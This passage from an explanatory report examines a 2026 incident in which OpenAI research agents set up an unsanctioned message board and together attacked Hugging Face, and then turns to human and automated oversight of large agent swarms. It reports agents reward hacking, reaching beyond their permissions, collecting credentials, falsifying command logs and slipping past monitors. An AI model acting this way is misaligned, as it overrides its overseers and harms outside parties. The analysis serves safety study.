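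The agents' persistence also contributed. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were more likely to end up on the board, since an agent that has tried every permitted approach and still has some of its allowance left will eventually try approaches that are not permitted. The set-up did not reward agents for reporting that a task could not be done.

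Training had also rewarded cheating. In one exercise described by OpenAI, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. It became more common as training went on, because training strengthens whatever earns a reward.

Nobody told the agents in July to cooperate, but OpenAI had rewarded models like them for cooperating, and the habit seems to have come from that training. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among subagents and exchange messages through an official tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised by leaving notes where others could read them. This sometimes helped them, so training reinforced it. The research model had also been trained during a period when agents were using an earlier message board.

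Agents adopted goals from one another without checking who was entitled to set them. An agent that has learned to accept work from an orchestrator may accept it from any message that looks like the orchestrator's.

This explanation fits the evidence well, but OpenAI reached it by reviewing past records, not by changing one factor at a time. The figures for impossible tasks and long budgets are strong because they compare agents within the same test. The evidence on teamwork is mainly that similar behaviour became more serious during training. Repeating the test with a model that had never trained in teams would show how much that training contributed. Wijk and colleagues didn't examine how the behaviour arose, and OpenAI locked away the research model after the incident.

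### Nine weeks of warning signs

The board of 8 July was not the first. The table combines the dates in OpenAI's two accounts with those in the independent report.

| Date in 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | In training, an agent leaves a note asking others for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. | None reported |
| Late May | An internal team observes message-board activity and forbidden internet access. | The observation leads to no wider action |
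| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace it to ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board. | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the shared service. | Staff remove the agents' access and rebuild the service, which also erases the board |
| 7–8 July | Tests resume, and agents build a new board within a day. | None reported |
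| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face. | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a break-in. | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
| 19–20 July | A security tool raises another alert. | OpenAI stops the tests and connects them to the break-in |

By 27 June, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a security test were exchanging messages over a channel nobody had given them. They treated the July crash as a security problem, closed the routes the agents had used, and let the tests resume. OpenAI says the leaders handling that response did not realise the message board existed or why it mattered. Erasing the board deleted the messages but did not change the model, whose tendency to look for other agents had led to the board.

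OpenAI's staff also did little to end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down unexpectedly, so activity had already fallen when Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. On 17 July, OpenAI was still asking about the break-in as a possible victim of it.

This was a local failure, as defined at the start of this report, because people could stop the agents once they looked. It was still a large one, because the agents worked together for eleven days before an alert led OpenAI to stop them, and an outside company suffered some of the harm. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but they were not running on these tests.

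### Would it happen outside a laboratory?

The incident happened under unusual conditions. OpenAI had switched off its product safeguards to measure what the models could do. The tasks required breaking into software, many had no solution, and some agents could keep trying for days. When OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some tests. However, about 5% of the agents in the incident ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers could already use, but without its usual protections.

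A reduction of that size matters a great deal, but its effect depends on the number of agents. One agent started the July board, and the rest only had to find it. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 would start such a board. Among 30,000 agents, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 95%

If safeguards make each agent 100 times less likely to do it, the chance that at least one agent does it falls to about 3%. With three million agents, that chance is back at 95%. Other agents would still have to join, and safeguards should make that less likely too. But a company can't conclude that a group of agents is safe just because each one rarely misbehaves on its own.

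People who have read the same reports disagree about what happened. The writer Venkatesh Rao describes the extremes. Some see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, and others see an ordinary security failure caused by poorly isolated software and an irresponsible test. In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) suggests that such agents may be forming tribes. Baronchelli writes in *AI: the swarm is here*, "This was not an awakening. It was coordination." On this view, the agents didn't need a shared mind, only a common objective, some skill, an opportunity and a way to pass on information.

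The group was a bigger problem than a single agent with the same priorities would have been. The agent that received the "GO" message had stopped before another agent urged it on. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents reached results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A commenter in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* denies that any group dynamic was involved, arguing that each agent cared more about its goal than about the law. The table of motives partly supports this view, since nearly all the agents wanted information that would help with their own task.

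Better-behaved agents would therefore have prevented the incident, but Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that aligning individual agents (making each act in accordance with human values) will not be enough in general. They argue that a collection of aligned agents need not make an aligned group, and that some agents in any shared environment will be badly aligned or not aligned at all. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten return with full holds. Next time, fewer captains will heed the warning. Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" to mean populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that remains unpredictable even if each agent is aligned.

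The pricing experiments support the first reason, since each agent did what its owner asked and customers paid more. The second depends on whether careless agents gain an advantage. Owners can be fined and have reputations to protect, so Bariach and Law overstate their case when they say that agents have no fines or reputations to restrain them. A hotel whose agent cheats customers can lose business or face a lawsuit if somebody finds out.

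In the Hugging Face attack, the agents that refused to join lost nothing, since the attack didn't raise anyone's score. The example of the fishing boats better fits what happened earlier, in training. Agents that broke the rules collected the reward, and training then made later versions of the model more like them. A market could have a similar effect if customers kept choosing whichever agent got results without knowing how it got them. The participants in Project Deal could not reliably tell a good result from a poor one, and would have found it even harder to tell which agents had behaved well.

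## Can people, or other AI systems, oversee thousands of agents?

A person who spent two minutes checking each agent in a 781-agent job like the one described earlier would need 26 hours, or more than three working days. The agents could finish the job in the time one of them takes to complete 50 steps. Two minutes is enough to skim a subagent's final report, but not to compare it with the files the subagent changed.

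If each agent needs two minutes of attention an hour, a supervisor can oversee at most 30 agents. The group of about 10,000 that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem would therefore need more than 330 supervisors working without breaks, plus someone to coordinate them.

Checking a random sample saves time. Reviewing 100 of the 781 agents takes about three hours and twenty minutes, and is almost certain to turn up any mistake that one agent in ten makes. But if only one agent has done something disastrous, there is only a 13% chance that the sample includes that agent. A firm can use samples to learn how good its agents usually are, but someone or something has to check every agent to catch a rare disaster reliably.

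### Tired and out of practice

Hiring more supervisors would help only if they stayed alert and knew the work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents makes people less alert and weakens their knowledge of the work.

Some researchers blame part of the difficulty of overseeing agents on design. Users have a goal of their own and are also supposed to check every step the agent takes towards it. Plans, written reasoning and tool calls appear faster than anyone can read them. After enough requests for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve, a habit known as approval fatigue. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

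Overseers can also lose their skills over time, a problem Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators practise less as a machine does more of the work, yet they have to take over in the rare emergencies that the machine can't handle. A travel officer who has not booked a flight by hand for two years may no longer notice that a 35-minute connection is too short.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers often train models on signs of users' approval. If tired supervisors approve any plan that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will make such plans more common, even if no developer intends this, and later supervisors will find less to question.

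The claim of lasting damage is stronger than the evidence for it. That evidence comes largely from other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of boredom, and early signs of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of it measures how well people supervise agents after a year of doing so. People might also adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but they could still adapt.

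### Approving 97% of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers more direct evidence on fatigue within a single session. It reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests for permission. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are harmless and an attentive person would also approve nearly all of them. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to think when they face one substantial question instead of many small ones.

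A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who notices. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

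The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at risk. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval. But even if developers at work caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

Many users avoid some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and almost half of the people who use Claude Code from the command line have created a rule that lets some commands run without approval. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant even more freedom, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

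Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies. Supervisors could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation, take enforced breaks, and regularly do some of the work without AI. Employers could plant known errors, much as Anthropic did, and give anyone who misses one a rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this testing is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse in performance reviews. Most of the remedies also take time from supervisors who already have too little.

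### Leaving approval to another model

Anthropic and OpenAI now let users pass most approvals to another model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes Anthropic's version. Actions such as reading a file go ahead without a check. For riskier ones, a model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, the model reconsiders the action, this time reasoning in writing. If the action is still blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user.

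Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases where Claude went beyond what a user wanted. The check missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. The check also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Suppose the 781 agents take ten actions each and one action in 1,000 is dangerous. About eight of the 7,810 actions are then dangerous. At these rates, the check blocks six or seven of those, misses one or two, and blocks 31 harmless actions by mistake. A supervisor has 38 blocked actions to review, and about one in six is dangerous, which is often enough to keep a person interested.

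Anthropic runs the check at hand-offs too. Inside a subagent, the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's message, so anything the orchestrator asks for looks authorised. The software therefore checks the instruction before the subagent receives it, while it can still detect that the user never made the request. When the subagent reports back, the software reviews everything it did, in case it followed a planted instruction. Failing the check before the hand-off stops the delegation, but failing the later review only adds a warning. This design targets the weakness that Sun and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found in chains of agents, but Anthropic gives no separate miss rate for hand-offs.

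OpenAI's reviewer checks actions that would take its coding agent Codex outside the sandbox, the sealed-off area in which Codex can act freely. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from use within the company, of which 720 required leaving the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward in four of the seven cases, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720. At the same ratios, the 781 agents would interrupt their supervisor about twice instead of 560 times.

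The reviewer approves 99% of what it sees, a higher share than Claude Code's users do. This is another reason not to judge a supervisor by its approval rate. In tests with invented cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that overstepped the user's wishes. It never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can be misled and doesn't guarantee security.

Results from real use also favour automatic approval. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison with planted commands, where auto mode blocked 89% of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems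 themselves.

### Judges that overrate the work

It's easier to recognise a dangerous command than to judge a finished piece of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, the test of freelance projects. The judge inspected the agent's files and the professional's, then decided whether a client would accept the agent's version. The Center adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about the same share of projects from four older models as people had, which was 3.3%.

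| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge's acceptance rate for GPT-5.5 works out to about 43 of 240 projects, while people accepted 15. At least 28 of the judge's acceptances were therefore wrong, and a client who relied on them would have paid for unacceptable work in about two-thirds of those cases.

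The Center's explanation is that judging a project takes the same skills as doing it, such as operating 3D software, and agents are still poor at that. Newer models probably also produce work that looks more professional than it is, so a standard strict enough for older models became too lenient. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it is useful for tracking progress, but a supervisor deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work needs more than a ranking. Companies that use AI judges should recheck them against human judges whenever the models being judged change, which in 2026 means every few months.

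Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, used AI for a harder task, reading about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each were one million tokens long, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators had six days, so they gave the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed large trees of subagents, and the work used roughly $400,000 worth of computing.

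These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the three investigators could check. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had.

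They relied on small checks where they could. For example, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the message board's activity, although the dataset recorded only a little over 90% of the board's activity because many transcripts had parts missing. They also used 20 exact times supplied by OpenAI to test their method of dating events. They thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that a human investigation could not have finished in the time available.

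### Alarms in hindsight

Monitors look much better in OpenAI's account of the same attack. OpenAI uses models to monitor agents' written reasoning and actions, and it says these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the Codex reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

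OpenAI calls this result preliminary, along with the hundredfold drop in agents' tendency to attack infrastructure under its product safeguards. That drop measures how agents behave, not how well anyone supervises them, although agents that attempt fewer attacks are easier to supervise. The claim about the alarm is more relevant, but OpenAI had improved its monitors for the review using what it learned from the attack, and an attack is easier to recognise after studying it. A fairer test would use attacks the monitors' developers had never seen and count false alarms on ordinary work.

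An early alarm is also useless if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack. The security team could have done the same with a message sent to it on 10 July.

OpenAI has since changed its rules so that the most serious alarms reach staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody responds. In June, a test continued while its dangers were unclear. Under the new rules, such uncertainty should be enough to stop a test, and this change may be more useful than better detection. A 30-minute limit is fast enough for an attack that develops over days, but too slow for a failure like the one at PocketOS, which lost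 its database in nine seconds.

### Two monitors with one blind spot

An obvious way to catch more is to add a second monitor. As with the two reviewers described earlier, the benefit depends on how far their errors overlap. The share of harmful actions that gets past both is

q² + ρ · q(1 − q)

where q is the share that each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With q at 10%, the two monitors together miss 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

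Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows how little a tired person adds as a second monitor. The automated check let 116 of the 1,053 commands through. The testers refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands, so they tended to miss the same commands as the automated check. Using both would have lowered the share that got through only from 11% to 10.4%. Even if the testers' errors had been unrelated to those of the automated check, the share would have fallen only to about 9.5%, because the testers caught so few commands of any kind.

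AI monitors are often similar to the agents they monitor. In late 2025, OpenAI used the same Codex model for the agent that wrote code and the agent that reviewed it (Trębacz, 2025, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*). Separating the roles helps, because a reviewer with no task to finish has less reason to treat a restriction as an obstacle. But if the model hasn't learned that a command erases backups, neither agent will catch the mistake.

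Giving the monitor and the agent different information can make their errors less alike. Anthropic's check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot talk it into approving something. When Anthropic included the explanations and the agent's tool results, the check did worse on the company's test of overstepping. But without them, if an agent cancels a job by number, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning could help determine this, and it could also catch bad intentions behind harmless-looking actions.

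The most independent second check may be something other than a language model, such as a database that waits 48 hours before deleting anything, because the delay applies even if every model makes the same mistake.

### Limits that work when nobody is watching

Ordinary computer security offers several such checks. OpenAI's report on the attack recommends protecting anything important with several independent controls, on the assumption that agents will get past any single one.

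The simplest safeguard is to give an agent only the access its task requires. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a sandbox that determines which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the internet. Permissions should also expire. If Crane's token for managing web domains had stopped working once that job was done, the PocketOS agent could not have used it. But Xu and colleagues found that narrow permissions are hard to write in advance.

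Each agent also needs its own identity, linked to a person or organisation that is responsible for it. In July, agents could create folders on OpenAI's shared service without logging in, so the messages on their board had no verified author. The investigators had to search the transcripts to work out which agent wrote each message. If every agent has its own login, staff can also cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

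Records of what agents did are useful only if the agents cannot alter them. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they examined, in which an agent had made the record of a command differ from the command it ran. All of these were obvious, small-scale tests. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different logs.

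Human approval works best when it is rare and reserved for actions such as payments, deletions and emails to strangers. If 20 of the 7,810 actions in the large job are irreversible, a supervisor can spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours. Someone has to identify those 20 in advance, which is difficult when the agents plan their own work. It's safer to have the payment system or the database require approval, since every agent has to go through it to pay or delete something.

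Finally, people need a way to stop every agent, including copies they have forgotten about. OpenAI began shutting down the tests on 19 July and reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work involving the responsible family of research models. It then found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The company is now building software to find and stop agents by type or task.

### What the law requires in 2026

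The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed legal rules on human oversight, which apply to what the Act calls high-risk systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the rules, the people overseeing a system must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret its output, intervene, and override or reverse what it does. They must also remain alert to automation bias.

None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them. According to the law firm VdA, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into products from 2 August 2028.

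According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act sorts systems by what people use them for, and the stand-alone category includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. An agent that screens job applicants would therefore need human oversight, but a coding agent that can erase a car-rental firm's bookings generally would not, no matter how much freedom it has.

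Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules describe what overseers must be able to do but don't address whether anyone can do it at every decision. A company could appoint a trained supervisor with full authority to intervene, and that person might still catch only one dangerous command in seven. A regulator could test for this by planting errors for the supervisor to catch.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written voluntary guidance specifically for agents. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers human accountability, approval checkpoints, agents' identities and limits on their permissions. Its advice is closer to the practical controls described above than the European rules are. A revision in May added practices for multi-agent systems, agents supplied by other companies and automation bias, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore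 IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

In the United States, the bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require developers to submit advanced AI systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. It would not limit how many agents one employee may supervise at a firm that uses them. Neither the AI Act nor Singapore's framework sets such a limit.

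## Can the gains be had without giving up control?

No law limits how many agents one employee may supervise, so each firm decides how much human review to pay for. Review limits how much the firm can gain. Suppose a job used to take 100 hours of human labour, and checking the agents' version takes 10. The firm needs those 10 hours even if its agents are free and instant, so the same staff can do at most ten times as much work. MIT Sloan reports that Tom Davenport, who studies how companies use AI, expects them to keep "some human in the loop" but thinks this undermines the productivity advantage that agents are supposed to bring.

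### The price of review

The cost of running the agents lowers the gain further:

gain = 1 / (r + a)

Here r is the cost of review and a is the cost of the agents, both as shares of the job's previous cost. Review is a weak link, like the tasks that hold back output in the growth models.

| Cost of agents | Gain with review at 10% | Gain with review at 5% | Gain with no review |
|---|---|---|---|
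| 50% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 10% | 5 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.1 | 16.7 | 100 |

Halving the review increases the work done per dollar by only 9% when agents cost half as much as the people they replace, but by 83% when they cost 1% as much. Either way, it saves $5 on a job that used to cost $100. But with the cheaper agents, a firm that halves its review can charge $6 when its careful rival has to charge $11, and will probably win most of the customers. Cheaper agents therefore give firms a stronger reason to review less, even if the agents are no more trustworthy than before.

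The limit hardly matters where agents can't yet do the job. In July, a client using the best agent on the Remote Labor Index would have had to reject five out of six projects, which is far from a tenfold gain.

It also matters little where checking takes little work. Once OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was in Lean, software could confirm every step. Mathematicians still have to check that the formal statement expresses the original problem, but the time this takes depends little on the proof's length, so r shrinks as the proof grows.

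Software tests help less, because an agent can pass a test without doing the job. The agent that stole a program it was supposed to recreate wondered in its written reasoning whether this was allowed, and concluded: "We just need solve. Fine." Lean would also accept a stolen proof, though it would reject a wrong one. OpenAI is now expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward it for stopping when a task is broken. An automated check can replace human review of the result, but a person or another system still has to monitor how the agent produced it.

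AI can do some of the monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors, though this varies a lot between uses. If agents cost 1% as much as the original labour, such monitoring brings the total to 1.2%, which reduces the gain from 100-fold to about 83-fold. Human review costing 10% as much as the original labour would reduce it to about ninefold. Most of the gain therefore depends on how far people can rely on AI monitors, which are better at spotting dangerous actions than at judging finished work.

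### Gradual disempowerment

The most pessimistic view is that the gains and the loss of control will arrive together. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than managers about investments and suppliers. They expect firms that insist on strict oversight to then lose business to firms that don't, and eventually to be displaced by them.

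People can lose influence even if no agent disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Labour receives about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Workers can strike, customers can boycott, and a state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to listen to them. If AI does the work, people lose much of this influence, even though they can still vote and shop.

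In the milder outcome, people become richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the worse one, they struggle to afford basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land and energy. People could thus go from nominal control to a lasting loss of control, and methods for making individual agents obedient would not be enough to prevent it.

Two further pressures would speed up the shift from people to agents. Employers pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but not for agents. And fewer people train for a task once it looks likely to be automated, so fewer can take it back later.

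Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios "depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". Jedlička points out that their feedback loops only make matters worse. In reality, people act on what they expect. Depositors who expect a bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to replace them may organise before it does. Jedlička also cites the historian Alex Roland, who held that a technology creates possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them.

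This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and stop the process. They expect opposition but think it would lose, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička makes a good case that other futures are possible, but does not show that this one is unlikely.

Firms do have a reason to cut review from 10% to 5%, but a law that held every firm to 10% would remove the careful firm's disadvantage and, with agents at 1%, still leave a ninefold gain. The law would have to cover foreign competitors too, or they would undercut everyone else. If governments can still set and enforce such a rule, only the last part of the gain requires giving up control.

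### Less freedom or fewer agents

Mitchell and colleagues want firmer limits and oppose building fully autonomous agents. They considered how greater autonomy affects each of a list of values. Accuracy suffers, for example, because a wrong step in a long plan leads to further wrong steps, whereas a wrong choice of tool does limited harm. Helpfulness improves because the agent needs less guidance. They conclude that semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control, offer "a more favorable risk-benefit profile".

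Their evidence is a review of research and product descriptions, so it can't establish how much benefit each level of autonomy adds, or that the second-highest level is the best place to stop. Their scale also ranks agents by what the model decides, not by what it can access. An agent that writes its own code in an isolated environment may be less dangerous than a much simpler one that can issue payments.

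Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, wants governments to outlaw large swarms of agents. He doesn't oppose agents in general and has co-written a book on them, but he thinks people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He quotes Google DeepMind researchers who, following the political economist Elinor Ostrom, call ease of monitoring the most important condition for governing a shared resource. The researchers are counting on agents to monitor one another, but Davenport wants people to do the monitoring, so he wants the groups kept small.

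A cap on the number of agents would work even if every monitor failed, and more agents do make it more likely that one of them will start something dangerous. But the number of agents is a poor measure of danger, since a single agent deleted PocketOS's database. A cap would also slow work down. Ten agents would need about ten years to do the 880,000 hours of work that OpenAI's 10,000 agents could do in 88 hours, although the proof may not have needed that much work.

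A rule against large swarms would also be hard to enforce. A firm could get around it by running a thousand groups of nine. In July, OpenAI was running what it believed were separate agents, so the rule would have applied only after they had found one another. A limit on how many agents can write to the same place or use the same password would more directly address what went wrong.

In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) describes an ordinary swarm as "a prompt management strategy", in which many focused prompts give better results than one cluttered prompt. On this view, a ban would outlaw a way of organising prompts. Newport added on 1 September that his account describes the swarms in popular coding products and could give the wrong impression of the Hugging Face attack.

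### Control as ordinary engineering

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think society has the time and the tools to stay in charge. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. After models improve, companies still have to build products with them, and other organisations have to change how they work. That change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are strict.

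Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people can keep control of AI without approving every step. Engineers already use audits, fail-safes, circuit breakers and narrow permissions to control machines that are faster or stronger than people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, partly because a poorly controlled system makes too many mistakes to be worth buying.

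In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they clarified that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant or predictable. That November, they wrote an article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligent AI arrives within a few years. Both sides agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it soon, and that AI should not yet make important decisions or run critical systems.

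Much of the evidence from 2026 supports their view. Only about a quarter of US businesses use AI. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated its workloads, removed vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are all ordinary security measures. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions is even simpler.

But ordinary engineering works only if it is done in time, and OpenAI made most of these changes after the attack, although one of its teams had already seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. Slow adoption elsewhere gives little protection against the companies that adopt fastest, because Hugging Face didn't have to use OpenAI's agents to be harmed by them. And programmers, who took up agents earlier than most workers, often switch off the checks.

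### Many narrow services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people could get the gains of very capable AI from many services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources, instead of from one general agent with lasting goals of its own. One service might design a bridge, a second look for faults in the design and a third estimate the cost, while people decided whether to build it. No service would have to pursue anything beyond its task, and even untrustworthy services could check each other if they differed enough and had few ways to collude.

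Teams of subagents resemble this design and show that dividing work this way can be productive. But most of today's subagents are narrow only in their instructions. The same general model often fills every role, because writing a new prompt costs far less than training a specialised model.

The July attack challenges Drexler's idea. Each agent had a single task, a budget and its own sealed-off environment, yet about 1,200 of them worked together. One wrote in its reasoning that it had started with its assigned challenge but had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". According to OpenAI, some agents stopped considering their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access for the group.

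Giving an agent a limited task evidently does not limit what the agent can do. But the attack did not meet two of the conditions that Drexler's argument depends on, since about 95% of the agents ran on the same model and all of them could communicate through a shared service. It is unclear whether specialised models from different developers, with no shared channel, would have done the same. Bariach and Law's point that a group of individually safe agents may not be safe would apply to such models too.

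### Where the positions part

Much of this disagreement is about facts. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest if checking work remains difficult while doing it becomes easy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on firms suffering the consequences of their failures. Drexler's depends on agents staying within their tasks, at least when their developers separate them properly. Anyone who expects people to learn from mistakes also has to assume they will take authority back from agents that misuse it.

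The formula for the gain shows why the speed of checking matters. If r and a both halve, the gain doubles and people keep the same share of the work. The pressure to review less grows when a falls much faster than r. In 2026, checking an agent's permissions came to take people much less work. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex, for instance, left a person with three requests to answer instead of 720. Judging a finished design or report did not improve as much, since an AI judge accepted more than twice as many freelance projects as people did. The pressure should therefore be greatest in open-ended work, where mistakes are also hardest to notice.

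Firms will pay for review if the failures it prevents would cost them more than the review does. Suppose reviewing a job costs $100. Without review, one job in 50 does $20,000 of damage, and review prevents half of these failures. Review then saves an average of $200 per job, twice its cost. But if three-quarters of the damage falls on other people, review saves the firm only $50 per job, and a firm that considers only its own costs will drop it.

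Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem. They observe that makers of self-driving cars with poor safety records lost out to a more careful competitor, whereas social media companies had little reason to prevent harms spread thinly over millions of users. Agents can cause either kind of harm. OpenAI itself bore part of the harm from the July attack. Experts told Fortune that the computing for its investigation probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026), and its research was also delayed. But in that case everybody could see who had run the agents. When PocketOS lost its data, car-rental firms that had never dealt with the agent had to reconstruct their bookings.

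When many owners' agents cause harm together, as with the high prices in the market experiments, there may be nobody who pays for it. Baronchelli asks whether a person harmed in this way could reach someone with the authority to put it right. He fears that a few platforms will each govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would prefer to divide powers among different institutions, as markets do.

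### Taking authority back

OpenAI took authority back after the attack. It stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports a second pause, in September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training in October but barred its most advanced models from accessing the internet during training.

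A company can evidently withdraw its agents' access to the live internet and still let them delegate to one another. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in early September used a stored copy of the internet instead. Mathematics suits this arrangement unusually well, but an agent that books flights needs the live internet.

OpenAI was also in a good position to stop, because its customer products kept running and its researchers still knew how to do their own work. A university that had closed its travel office could not switch off its agents so easily. Although OpenAI took authority away from some agents, it plans to give more to others, and it expects models soon to "drive most security work, including defending against other models".

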